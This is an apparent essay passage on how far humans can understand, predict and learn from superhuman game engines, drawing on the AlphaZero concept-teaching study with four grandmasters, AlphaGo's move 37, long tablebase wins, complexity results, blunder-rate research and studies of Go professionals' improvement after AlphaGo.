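One filter tested whether a candidate concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that illustrated the concept and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

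The other filter was for novelty. The researchers worked out one set of basic patterns from the network's numbers in AlphaZero's games and another from its numbers in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns did, however many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

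Many of the 98 per cent of candidates that were rejected were already familiar to humans or applied to only one position, so their rejection does not show that humans cannot understand them. The researchers selected the remaining candidates for being teachable, so these are not a fair sample of AlphaZero's play.

The researchers counted the independent patterns that the network's numbers formed in AlphaZero's games and in human games, which gives a rough indication of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is new. In one late layer they counted 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. These figures are consistent with AlphaZero sharing most of its chess knowledge with humans and adding some of its own. But the number of patterns is only a loose stand-in for the number of ideas, and a few new ideas may matter a great deal.

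### The test with four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in every puzzle. Then they were shown AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without an explanation of the idea behind them. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

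All four improved. The researchers published the scores without names, so nobody outside the study can tell which player got which result.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

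The cause of the gain is harder to establish. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and with only four per concept, an easier second set could have made a large difference. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced look for unusual ideas anyway. A comparison group could have shown what caused the gain. The researchers gave their student network random positions as a comparison, but they had no grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before the second test. Schut and colleagues fairly call the result a proof of concept.

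The players' first answers may be more informative than their improvement. These players were among the best in the world and had time to analyse each position in depth, and they found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles. They would surely do better in ordinary positions, because the researchers chose puzzles where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. But a player would need to find something new in positions like those in the puzzles.

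### A detour by a bishop

One of the puzzles shows that a move can be easy to explain but hard to find. White has to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3 anyway.

White makes the detour to draw the black pawn from h7 to h6, which makes Black's king less safe. Four moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out with the better position. If the pawn is still on h7, the same sacrifice loses. A club player can follow this explanation, but finding the move requires seeing the queen sacrifice in advance and noticing that it depends on where the pawn is.

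This makes it doubtful that the grandmaster lacked a concept. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, makes this objection using the same puzzle. Strong players already know that it can be useful to provoke a weakness near the king. According to the post, they often notice such ideas but reject them because they miss a critical move further on or can't weigh them properly against the alternatives. The earlier version of the study provides some support for this, since Schut and colleagues recorded players who mentioned AlphaZero's move in some puzzles but chose a different one.

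Other moves in the study went against players' habits as well as their calculations. In one position, White's queen and rooks were ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would have continued the attack. AlphaZero pulled the queen back and began to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan was slow and gave Black a chance to recover, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage. In another position, AlphaZero moved its queen to prepare to give up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who saw that solution explained correctly what the queen move achieved, and called the pawn advance "not natural".

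The pawn advance and the bishop's detour were examples of the same concept, but Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the two had in common. They gave only a tentative description, involving short-term threats that serve long-term aims. So people can explain an engine's moves one at a time without knowing the general idea that produced them. The grandmaster who studied this concept missed all four puzzles at first, then solved two of the four new ones. If that was real learning, the player picked up something that nobody has managed to put into words.

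### Move 37

The most famous example of a baffling engine move comes from Go. On 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of his. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It is common on lower lines, but professionals had long believed that on the fifth line it gave the opponent too much territory along the edge.

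Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move very strange. His co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said it was not a human move but soon came to find it beautiful. DeepMind reported that an AlphaGo network trained on human games estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

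Professionals later explained the move in ordinary Go terms. It gave Lee territory at the edge but gave AlphaGo influence over the centre, where the stone worked with other black stones elsewhere on the board. That influence turned out to be worth more than the territory. The professional An Younggil admired the move but did not think it had decided the game. He also praised Lee's reply and believed the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Fifth-line shoulder hits have since become normal in professional play.

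This explanation is weaker than the one for the bishop's detour. Players trade territory for influence in every game of Go, so they could defend many bad moves the same way. Professionals already knew they had to weigh the two, but in this position they gave the edge too much weight, and AlphaGo did not. They can now say which way they were wrong, but not how much the influence will be worth next time.

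### Wins that nobody can explain

Some perfect play seems impossible to explain. Around 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found an ending in which a rook and knight beat two knights. With best play on both sides, it takes 243 moves to reach a capture that leads to a simpler won ending, and 262 to reach mate. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through the moves and found them eerie. He wrote that every move was the truth, but that it was like having the meaning of life revealed "in Estonian". He thought that a grandmaster understood the moves no better than a beginner who had learned the rules the day before.

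The records have grown longer as tablebases have covered more pieces. In October 2005 Krabbé reported on his web page *Rook handling* that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had found a 290-move win. They found a 517-move win the following year, and in 2012 a tablebase built in Moscow produced a forced mate in 549, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Krabbé called the moves in all the longer sequences incomprehensible.

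Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the term *human window* for the limited range of methods that people can follow and use. A program can play well by storing the answer to every position, with hardly any calculation, or by storing very little and calculating millions of positions. People can do neither, so human experts remember a moderate number of patterns and rules and calculate a few moves ahead. A tablebase is outside the window because it needs too much memory, and Deep Blue was outside it because it needed too much calculation.

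A program that calculates in a way people can't follow can still produce moves they understand. Deep Blue found its pawn sacrifice by calculation, while Kasparov saw the point of it by judging the pawn structure. Nobody has found a similar way for people to understand the longest tablebase wins. There may not be one, because the full reason a move wins is that every possible defence fails, and there may be no shorter explanation.

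Some of the strangeness may come from the way the tables choose moves. The winning side takes the quickest win, even if a slower one follows a clearer plan. The losing side holds out for as many moves as possible, even when another defence would be harder for a human to meet. In the 1970s Walter Browne, a former US champion, tried to win with a queen against a rook, with a database by the computer scientist Ken Thompson defending. Textbooks treated the ending as a routine win, but the database's unfamiliar defence kept Browne from winning within the fifty moves allowed. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again from a new position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. So a strong player can learn to use play that looks alien at first, at least with only four pieces on the board.

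The record wins hardly ever matter in practice. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the defender in Stiller's ending would escape long before the end. But these wins count against the second premise of the argument from universal explainers, that a working plan works for reasons humans can understand. The players can see every move and know every rule, and a computer can prove that the plan works. Deutsch could reply that people lack only memory and speed, or that somebody may yet find a simple explanation. Neither reply would help a player who had to understand the plan during the game.

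### Explanations or rationalisations?

A player who explains an engine's move may be giving the real reason it works, or one that only sounds good. Strong players are especially at risk of giving a reason that only sounds good, because they know so many principles. Chess players value both attack and caution, and both material and activity, so some principle will fit nearly any move.

An explanation of why a move works can be correct without describing how the engine chose it, as Kasparov found with the pawn sacrifice. The reasons a move works matter more for beating an engine, and players can test them without examining the program.

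One way to test an explanation of an engine's move is to change a detail of the position. If White's queen sacrifice works because Black's pawn is on h6, it should fail with the pawn on h7, and it does. The explanation for the bishop's detour passes a test it could have failed. The explanation of move 37 is harder to test this way, because moving one stone on a Go board changes both territory and influence at once.

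Another test would ask experts to judge a mixture of engine moves and plausible but weaker ones without knowing which was which. If they could not tell them apart, their later praise for the engine's moves would be weak evidence that they understood them. Experimenters could also tell some experts that a weak move came from Stockfish. Experts who explained it as fluently as a real engine move would be rationalising. The comments that Schut and colleagues collected cannot rule out such rationalising, since the grandmasters knew that the solutions came from AlphaZero.

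Predicting the engine's choice in a new position is a stricter test, because the player has to answer before seeing the engine's move. The last set of puzzles in Schut's study tested this. The rise from 25 to 47 per cent is some evidence that the grandmasters had understood the earlier solutions, but it is weaker because the study had no comparison group.

A fair prediction test needs positions where one move is clearly best. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch four times and looked at its reply to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave a knight move a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave a pawn move nearly as high a probability. Grandmasters consider the moves equally good. Someone who understood the opening perfectly still could not know which move a particular network gave the higher probability, so a wrong prediction there would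 not show a lack of understanding.

A player who could predict every move AlphaZero makes could play as well as AlphaZero, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. This is known as Vingean unpredictability. Understanding AlphaZero's moves should help a player predict them, but the player may still get many wrong.

### What players can do, and in which positions

In ordinary positions, strong players have all four abilities. Engines recapture, develop their pieces and defend against threats as masters do, and a master can often predict such a move and would have played it too. This part of engine play best fits the AI researcher Ted Sanders's view that AlphaZero was mostly comprehensible.

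When a surprising move has a concrete purpose that becomes clear a few moves later, players can usually explain it, and they can check the explanation. They can sometimes recognise the move's strength without help, but only if they calculate far enough. The four grandmasters' first scores suggest that even the best players rarely predict or produce such moves in the hardest positions.

Strong players can understand a move that depends on judging a long-term trade, such as move 37, after it is played, but their understanding is less exact. They can say what the engine gained and gave up. Their first impression of the move may be wrong, as it was for some professionals watching Lee's game, and their explanation may not help them judge the next trade.

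In the longest tablebase wins, players have none of the four abilities, beyond looking up the right move.

Most human losses to engines are unlike those endings. In the Jerusalem games at rook odds, the humans mostly lost by overlooking things a master could have seen. These games are enough to show that people can lose to play they are able to understand. If other games turn out to be beyond human explanation, that would not help the argument from universal explainers, because people who may never understand a plan cannot rely on understanding it in time.

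## Why does understanding a move not let a player find it or answer it?

To explain a chess move, a commentator usually shows one line of play: the move, the most natural reply, and the moves that lead to the advantage. A player who has to find the move starts without that line. With about 35 legal moves per turn, the next three turns by each side can go about 1.8 billion (35^6) ways. A club player might follow any one of these lines in a minute, but following all of them at that speed would take about 3,500 years.

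*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) points out that a top player realistically considers far fewer moves than the rules allow. Someone who looks at only three moves per turn has 729 lines to examine over the same six half-moves. But if the right move isn't among the three, the player never sees anything that follows from it. Most players would leave out a move like AlphaZero's bishop detour. An explanation of the detour gives the reader both the move and the one continuation that matters, so the reader can skip most of the search.

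### An explanation is not a proof

A move is good only if it works against every reply, and an explanation covers very few of them. Suppose a chess player plans three moves, with one answer prepared for each reply. The opponent has about 35 choices on each of three turns, so there are 35 × 35 × 35, or about 43,000, lines to check. Most of the replies are harmless because they ignore the threat, but one good reply is enough to refute the idea. Even checking every line would prove a win only if each line ended in a position the player already knew to be won.

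After the game, a commentator can skip much of the calculation because an engine has already done it. During the game, a player can think of an equally convincing explanation for a sacrifice that fails. The queen sacrifice in the AlphaZero puzzle, for example, fails without the detour.

Kasparov once saw a winning move and rejected it because he couldn't work out how it won. He was playing Viswanathan Anand, then the world's number two, in Las Palmas on 12 December 1996. On move 20 he thought for a long time about pushing a pawn to g4 but moved a bishop instead, and the game ended in a draw. Friedel (2012) recounts in *A history of cheating in chess (4)* that he had followed the game in the press room with the engine Fritz, and told Kasparov afterwards that the pawn push would have won. "But I saw that! It didn't work," Kasparov replied, and asked to see how it did. His assistant then dictated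 the winning lines to both players. In one of them the decisive move, which Fritz had found, comes nine moves after the pawn push.

Kasparov told the magazine *Der Spiegel* the next day that with a computer he could have produced the full line within five minutes, and that it would have given him the confidence to play such moves. He had the idea but needed a way to check it. Later engines found the move easily. In a letter included in ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan reported that the engine Rybka 3 detected the pawn push several moves in advance.

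Understanding a threat helps a player answer it, because it shows which defences are worth considering. But the player still has to check that a defence holds against everything the opponent could do next, and the opponent may have a second threat that the defence doesn't meet.

### Could a simple rule replace the calculation?

In some games, players who understand the winning strategy hardly need to calculate. In nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, yet have a very easy winning strategy. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and always leaves an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones,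 and taking two objects from the heap of 3 corrects it.

In nim, understanding this rule is enough to find a winning move in every position that has one. Nim also shows that the huge number of lines in chess does not prove that chess is hard, and Fraenkel asks whether chess might have an easy strategy that nobody has discovered.

No rule as quick to apply as the one for nim can determine, for every position on boards of every size, whether a particular side can force a win at chess or Go. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is *EXPTIME-complete* for chess, and Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Both results are about generalised games, which can be played on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger chessboards. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows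 exponentially with the size of the problem, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Any method that gives the right answer for every position must therefore take exponentially longer, in the worst cases, as the board grows.

Most results about hard problems depend on unproved assumptions, but EXPTIME-completeness doesn't. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the field, describes it as one of the few true lower bounds on the time a problem needs. Lichtenstein and Sipser had earlier shown a weaker result, that Go is *PSPACE-hard*. That rules out a fast method only if some problems that computers can solve with a modest amount of memory can't be solved quickly, which nearly everyone in the field believes but nobody has proved.

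The result also depends on the rules. Generalised chess games can last an exponential number of moves, but a suitably enlarged fifty-move rule prevents this and puts chess in the class PSPACE, so the proof that it requires exponential time no longer applies. *Go Complexities* notes that Robson's theorem applies to Japanese rules. Chinese rules forbid a return to any earlier position, so the right move can depend on the whole history of the game. Wolfe reports Robson's conjecture that this makes the problem complete for exponential space, a class at least as hard as EXPTIME. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) announces this result for a version of the problem that describes the history in compressed form.

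The theorems don't directly settle how hard the ordinary games are. They describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, but ordinary chess is always played on an 8 by 8 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the right move in each one. Lichtenstein and Sipser make this point about Go on the usual 19 by 19 board. A short rule that works only on an ordinary chessboard would not contradict the theorems either. The theorems also concern the hardest positions, which need not resemble those in real games. Bob Hearn, who had worked on these problems a good deal, doubted that the results were really relevant to computer Go.

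The theorems also can't explain why engines beat people, because they apply to engines and people alike. Stockfish has not solved chess, and to win it only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent.

But complexity theory suggests that some winning moves have no short explanation. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) mentions the widespread belief that evaluating general games lies outside NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If this is right, some winning positions on large boards have no short proof that they are won. The longest tablebase wins, which Krabbé found incomprehensible, may be small examples of this, although the theory doesn't show that they are.

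### How small errors accumulate

A player doesn't need the best move every time. An adequate move, one that doesn't spoil the position, is enough, but the player has to keep finding them. As an illustration, suppose that a game contains 40 critical decisions and a player finds an adequate move 98 per cent of the time. The chance of getting through the whole game without an error is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

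The player will therefore make at least one error in more than half of their games, and may later be able to explain every error.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors probably cluster, because a player who is tired or short of time is more likely to err on every move. If the player were perfect in half of their games and 96 per cent reliable in the rest, the average would still be 98 per cent, but the chance of an error-free game would rise to about 60 per cent. In a longer game, with 80 independent decisions at 98 per cent reliability, the chance falls to 20 per cent, so an engine gains by keeping the game difficult for as long as possible.

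Errors often go unpunished in games between humans because the opponent may miss them or soon make one too. Engines miss far fewer errors. The Jerusalem games, in which no human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, are consistent with this, although Lichess' accuracy score is not the percentage of adequate moves.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, measured how often people go wrong by comparing their moves with perfect play. They used only positions with six pieces or fewer, where a tablebase gives the true result of every move. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, and excluded lost positions because no move can make those worse. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by strong players in international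 tournaments.

They measured the danger in a position by its *blunder potential*, $\beta$, which is the fraction of legal moves that are blunders. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability $\beta$. Real players did much better, roughly as if each sound move were $c$ times as likely to attract them as each blunder. Their blunder rate would then be

$$\frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

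The best fit was about $c = 15$ for the amateurs and $c = 100$ for the tournament players. The table shows the blunder rates the formula gives with these values.

| Legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The formula fits only approximately, but it gives an idea of how often strong players blunder in endings that chess books explain at length. When nearly every possible move is wrong, these players blunder about once in twelve decisions.

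The position usually mattered more than the player. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate by more than a difference of 600 rating points did. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves so that guessing would be right half the time. The program was right 75 per cent of the time when given the difficulty of the position, but only 55 per cent when given the players' ratings and 53 per cent when given the time left. Adding the ratings and the time to the difficulty did not improve its predictions.

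Skill still matters in chess because small differences on single moves become large ones over a whole game. In the illustration above, cutting the error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent raises the chance of an error-free game from 45 to 67 per cent. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1800 is expected to score about 97 per cent of the points against one rated 1200. A spectator who compares single moves might see little difference between the two players, and both might explain the game equally well.

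The study covers only simple endings, and its data on time come from games in which each player had three minutes, so the blunder rates don't carry over to a slow game with most of the pieces on the board. Anderson and colleagues also leave open whether stronger players deliberately steer their opponents into positions with a high blunder potential. If difficulty matters as much as their results suggest, an opponent who can choose difficult positions has a large advantage. Leela's odds networks probably learned to do something like this in training.

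### When the explanation comes too late

The purpose of a quiet engine move may become clear only several moves later. By then the position may be lost, and even a player who fully understands the plan can only hope the engine makes a mistake. To do better, the player must understand the move when it is played, or predict it and prepare an answer. But a weaker player can't predict every move a stronger one will make, a limit known as Vingean unpredictability.

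Noticing that a position is difficult is not enough to find a good move either. Anderson and colleagues found that players blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, even in the same position and with similar time left on the clock. This is presumably because players who didn't know what to do were more likely to stop and think, and the extra seconds weren't enough for them to work it out.

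*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026), a study of cheating, estimates how much help at the right moment is worth. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other. A third copy, rated 3190, analyzed the game and could supply a few of White's moves. Each result is an average over a million games.

| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
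| One hint, at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five hints, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-timed hint | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed hints | 0.822 |

The helper decided when to give a hint by estimating how much a strong move would improve White's final result and comparing that with the expected gain from waiting. A simpler method, which gave the hint as soon as the strong move was better than White's own by a fixed margin, raised the score to 0.656. With four hints, a version of this simpler method reached 0.907. Under the Elo formula, a player would be expected to score 0.705 against an opponent rated about 150 points lower, and 0.822 against one rated about 265 points lower.

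A single hint at a random moment achieved nothing because most moves in a game matter little, or the player finds a good one anyway. A few moves decide the result, so someone could understand nearly every move as it was played and still lose because of one or two.

The experiment used weakened engines, which don't make the same mistakes as people. Keren estimates that one well-timed hint would raise a human's score to about 0.63, but he has not tested this with human players. The well-timed hints told White when to look and what to play, so the results don't show how much the timing alone would help.

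Kasparov thought that knowing when to look for a decisive move could be enough to find it. He said that if Friedel could have signalled "now!" at the critical moment against Anand, he would have worked out the pawn push and played it. He told this story after a dinner in London in December 2011, where a team of leading grandmasters had played several tables of guests. Kasparov was advising the table where Friedel sat with Rachel Reeves, a British politician and former girls' champion. When one grandmaster made a careless pawn move, Kasparov said only "wow". Friedel and Reeves found the bishop sacrifice that refuted it in less than a minute, and their table won.

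Players learn from "Wow" that there is something to find, though not what the move is or why it works. That is reason enough to search longer and take strange moves seriously. Anyone who reads an explanation of an engine's game gets the same hint, because the commentator stops at the moves that matter. The four grandmasters who tried AlphaZero's puzzles had it too. In a game, without that hint, they would probably have found even fewer of its moves.

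People are only moderately good at recognizing positions where a player is likely to blunder. Anderson and colleagues ran an online quiz in which each question showed two endgame positions from real games, along with the players' ratings and remaining time. Participants had to pick the one in which White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69 per cent of the time, and the prediction program was right 79 per cent of the time. The participants also had information that a player at the board lacks, because they knew that White had blundered in one of the two positions.

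### Moves that need a follow-up

Even a player who finds the engine's move may not benefit from it. An attacking sacrifice may work only because of a quiet move four turns later, and a player who misses the quiet move has given up material for nothing. Defenders have the same problem, because one correct reply rarely ends an engine's attack. Hamade and colleagues say that players commonly take an engine's recommendation and then find that they can't follow it up.

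Their experiments measured this with programs. Each side was a team of a strong engine and a weak partner, who could not consult each other. Before every move, a coin toss decided which of them would play it. The weak partner was a version of Maia, a program that imitates human players, trained on games by people rated about 1100. One team's strong engine was a small version of Leela, and the other's was one of three new programs that took the weak partner into account.

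All three new programs won their matches against Leela's team. One of them looked two half-moves ahead and considered every way the coin tosses could go. Its team scored 66.5 per cent, although the same program scored only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move compared with Leela's 1.16. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner. Part of this difference arose because the program set traps for Leela's partner. Hamade and colleagues also found that it left its own partner in positions that were easier to play.

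The strongest move for Leela can be a poor choice when Maia has to play the next one. Nakamura has made a similar point about a team game in which one player names a type of piece and the other decides how to move it. He says that with a weaker partner, he often picks moves that suit the partner instead of the best ones. A reader commenting on an Asimov Press essay compared this to darts, where an inaccurate player shouldn't aim for the triple 20, and added that they wouldn't know what to do after a move 37.

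The chance of finding an entire line is the product of the chances of finding each move, so it can fall quickly. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models the chance of finding the best move as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better the best move is than the second best, in hundredths of a pawn. $\Delta_0$ is smaller for stronger players, and he chose 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the best move is always better by 0.3 of a pawn, an expert finds it 95 per cent of the time and a beginner 57 per cent. The expert then has a 68 per cent chance of finding a line of eight half-moves, and the beginner about 1 per cent. Those eight include the opponent's best replies, which the player also has to foresee.

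Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations are often of limited practical use to people. In the model, experts had the most trouble in roughly level positions, which made up almost two thirds of the sample. But he based his assumed skill values on earlier research and did not measure how these players chose their moves. The model also exaggerates how serious some mistakes are, because it treats a choice between two nearly equal moves as hard even though a player who picks the slightly worse one loses almost nothing.

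Keren compared how well humans and weakened engines use an advantage. He looked at games in which White's position on move 30 was worth an average score of 0.75, according to estimates he had fitted to games between the engines. From such positions, the engines scored 0.81 and humans rated about 1500 on Lichess scored 0.64. When the advantage came on move 15, the engines scored 0.67 and the humans 0.58. The engines' rating scale may not match Lichess's, so some of the gap could come from a difference in strength. But a player who gets an excellent position from an engine's move still has to win it, and players at this level often don't.

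In common openings, by contrast, human results differ only slightly from the engine's evaluation. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, a study that has not been peer reviewed, Park (2026) took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rated as level to within a tenth of a pawn and collected 16.1 million occurrences of them in Lichess games. After he adjusted for the players' ratings, results typically favoured one side by about two percentage points. They mostly favoured the same side in a separate group of accounts, and the side that did worse also spent longer thinking. Some positions may therefore be harder for one side to play even though the engine rates them as equal, but Park can't rule out that the players who choose certain openings know them unusually well. He studied only positions that thousands of people reach, so his result is weak evidence about rare positions in which only one move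 keeps the advantage.

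## Has studying engines let humans catch up?

Walter Browne played Ken Thompson's chess machine Belle with a queen against a rook. He failed to win the first time, then succeeded after a couple of weeks of study. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, dates the second game to 1978. Schaeffer, in *(Game-)tree searcher search*, puts Thompson's demonstration in 1977, and Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, remembers the early 1980s. Lists of Belle's games also give 1978, which is probably right.

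The ending has 1.9 million legal positions. Browne started his first game from one of only two in which the queen needs the full 31 moves to win against the best defence. The fifty-move limit left him 19 moves to spare, but after 45 moves he saw that he could no longer win in time and accepted a draw.

Other leading players did no better. According to Friedel, they would say the win was quite easy, then fail again and again. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, the champion before him, made a hurried attempt in a press room and failed too. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old who later played for the world title, failed one day at Friedel's house. He worked out a method in his head in bed that night, and the next morning he won with flawless play.

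Neither Browne nor Leko could have memorised 1.9 million positions, so they must have found ideas that covered many positions at once. Browne won his second game through repeated *zugzwang*, in which a player would be safe if they could pass but has to make a move that spoils the position. The English grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote a book about endings without pawns, thinks a strong player can work out the last stage of the win at the board but must learn the previous stage in advance. A player can learn that earlier stage from two model positions, and its key move pulls the queen back from a square where it looks dominant.

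Understanding this ending did make players better at it, but the ending is unusually forgiving for learners. The same few patterns recur, and a player who wastes a move can usually try again. The Icelandic grandmaster Hannes Stefánsson once won it despite wasting at least seven moves by Nunn's count. Even strong players still get it wrong. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich, one of the best players in the world, had the queen in this ending and was still winning on move 111, when he allowed his opponent to force stalemate.

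### A Go opening that professionals used to avoid

Go has not been solved, so professionals have had to learn from engines without a record of perfect play to study. One idea they adopted is the early 3-3 invasion. Players often begin by placing a stone on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can then invade the corner on the third line from both edges and secure a small territory there. In return, the first player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

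Teachers used to warn against invading this way early in the game, because the wall has the most influence while the board is empty. Around the beginning of 2017, AlphaGo invaded early anyway. It often skipped two customary exchanges that make the corner safer but strengthen the opponent's wall. Skipping them let AlphaGo play elsewhere sooner and left weaknesses in the wall. Professionals soon copied the invasion, and it is now a standard opening.

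Players can explain why a line of play learned from an engine works and use it in their own games. But it gives them no advantage over other people who have learned it, and no element of surprise against an engine.

### What happened to professional Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, tested whether such borrowing improved professional play. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move they used the engine Leela Zero to calculate

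$$\Delta = V(\text{engine's move}) - V(\text{human's move})$$

where $V$ is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the human chose the engine's move, $\Delta$ is zero. On average, a move cost the player 3.49 percentage points.

Players' loss per move barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It fell much more after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs became available to everyone. Shin and his co-authors conclude that players learned little from seeing AlphaGo's moves and much more from seeing its successors' reasoning. These programs showed players how they would answer any move and how much each alternative changed the chance of winning.

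That may be right, but the new programs also let professionals check any position as often as they liked. A player who got thousands of answers might have improved even without seeing the reasoning. Professionals had also had only a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas before the new programs arrived. And the study used Leela Zero to judge the moves, so players who had trained with that program could score well partly by learning which kinds of moves it rated highly.

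Professionals who were doing military service and could not study with engines showed no improvement, which supports the view that access to engines mattered. But they may also have had less time for any kind of practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the engines.

A larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), analysed more than 5.8 million professional Go moves played between 1950 and 2021, taking up to the first 60 moves of each game. The study measured decision quality as 100 minus the loss in winning chances, as estimated by KataGo. Quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. A before-and-after study can't rule out causes other than engines, but any alternative explanation would have to account for the timing.

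The researchers also looked for the "novel move" in each game, the first move that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in their collection. It had tended to come later as the collection grew, but after AlphaGo it suddenly started to come earlier. The table compares the estimated quality of novel moves and all other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number.

| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
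|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 points |
| Novel moves | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as other moves. Before AlphaGo, leaving known sequences of moves usually put a player at a disadvantage, and afterwards this disadvantage had nearly vanished. But each game has only one novel move by this definition, so the other moves account for nearly all of the total improvement. An early novel move might still have led to positions that the player handled better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

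### Learned or memorised?

To test whether professionals had improved only by memorising engine moves without understanding them, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also become better since AlphaGo, so exact copying can't explain the whole gain.

Players also improved in the later part of the opening, on moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier sequence in the collection, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the whole board. Play improved too on moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, which would have interrupted a memorised sequence.

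Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that an engine had played against itself and treated them as if they had been played just before AlphaGo. If players had been copying their new moves from engines, many of those moves should no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests are good evidence that players aren't just memorising whole games, but weaker evidence that they aren't memorising sequences for parts of the board. A player who has memorised the 3-3 invasion can use it in any corner with the right stone in place, even if the full position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be one that another engine recommended.

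In the 2020 study, players improved only in the first 50 moves of a game, and games lasted 216 moves on average. They did not improve between moves 51 and 140, where the stones interact in more complicated ways and games have less in common. People seem to learn best from engines in situations that recur, whether they understand the moves or remember them.

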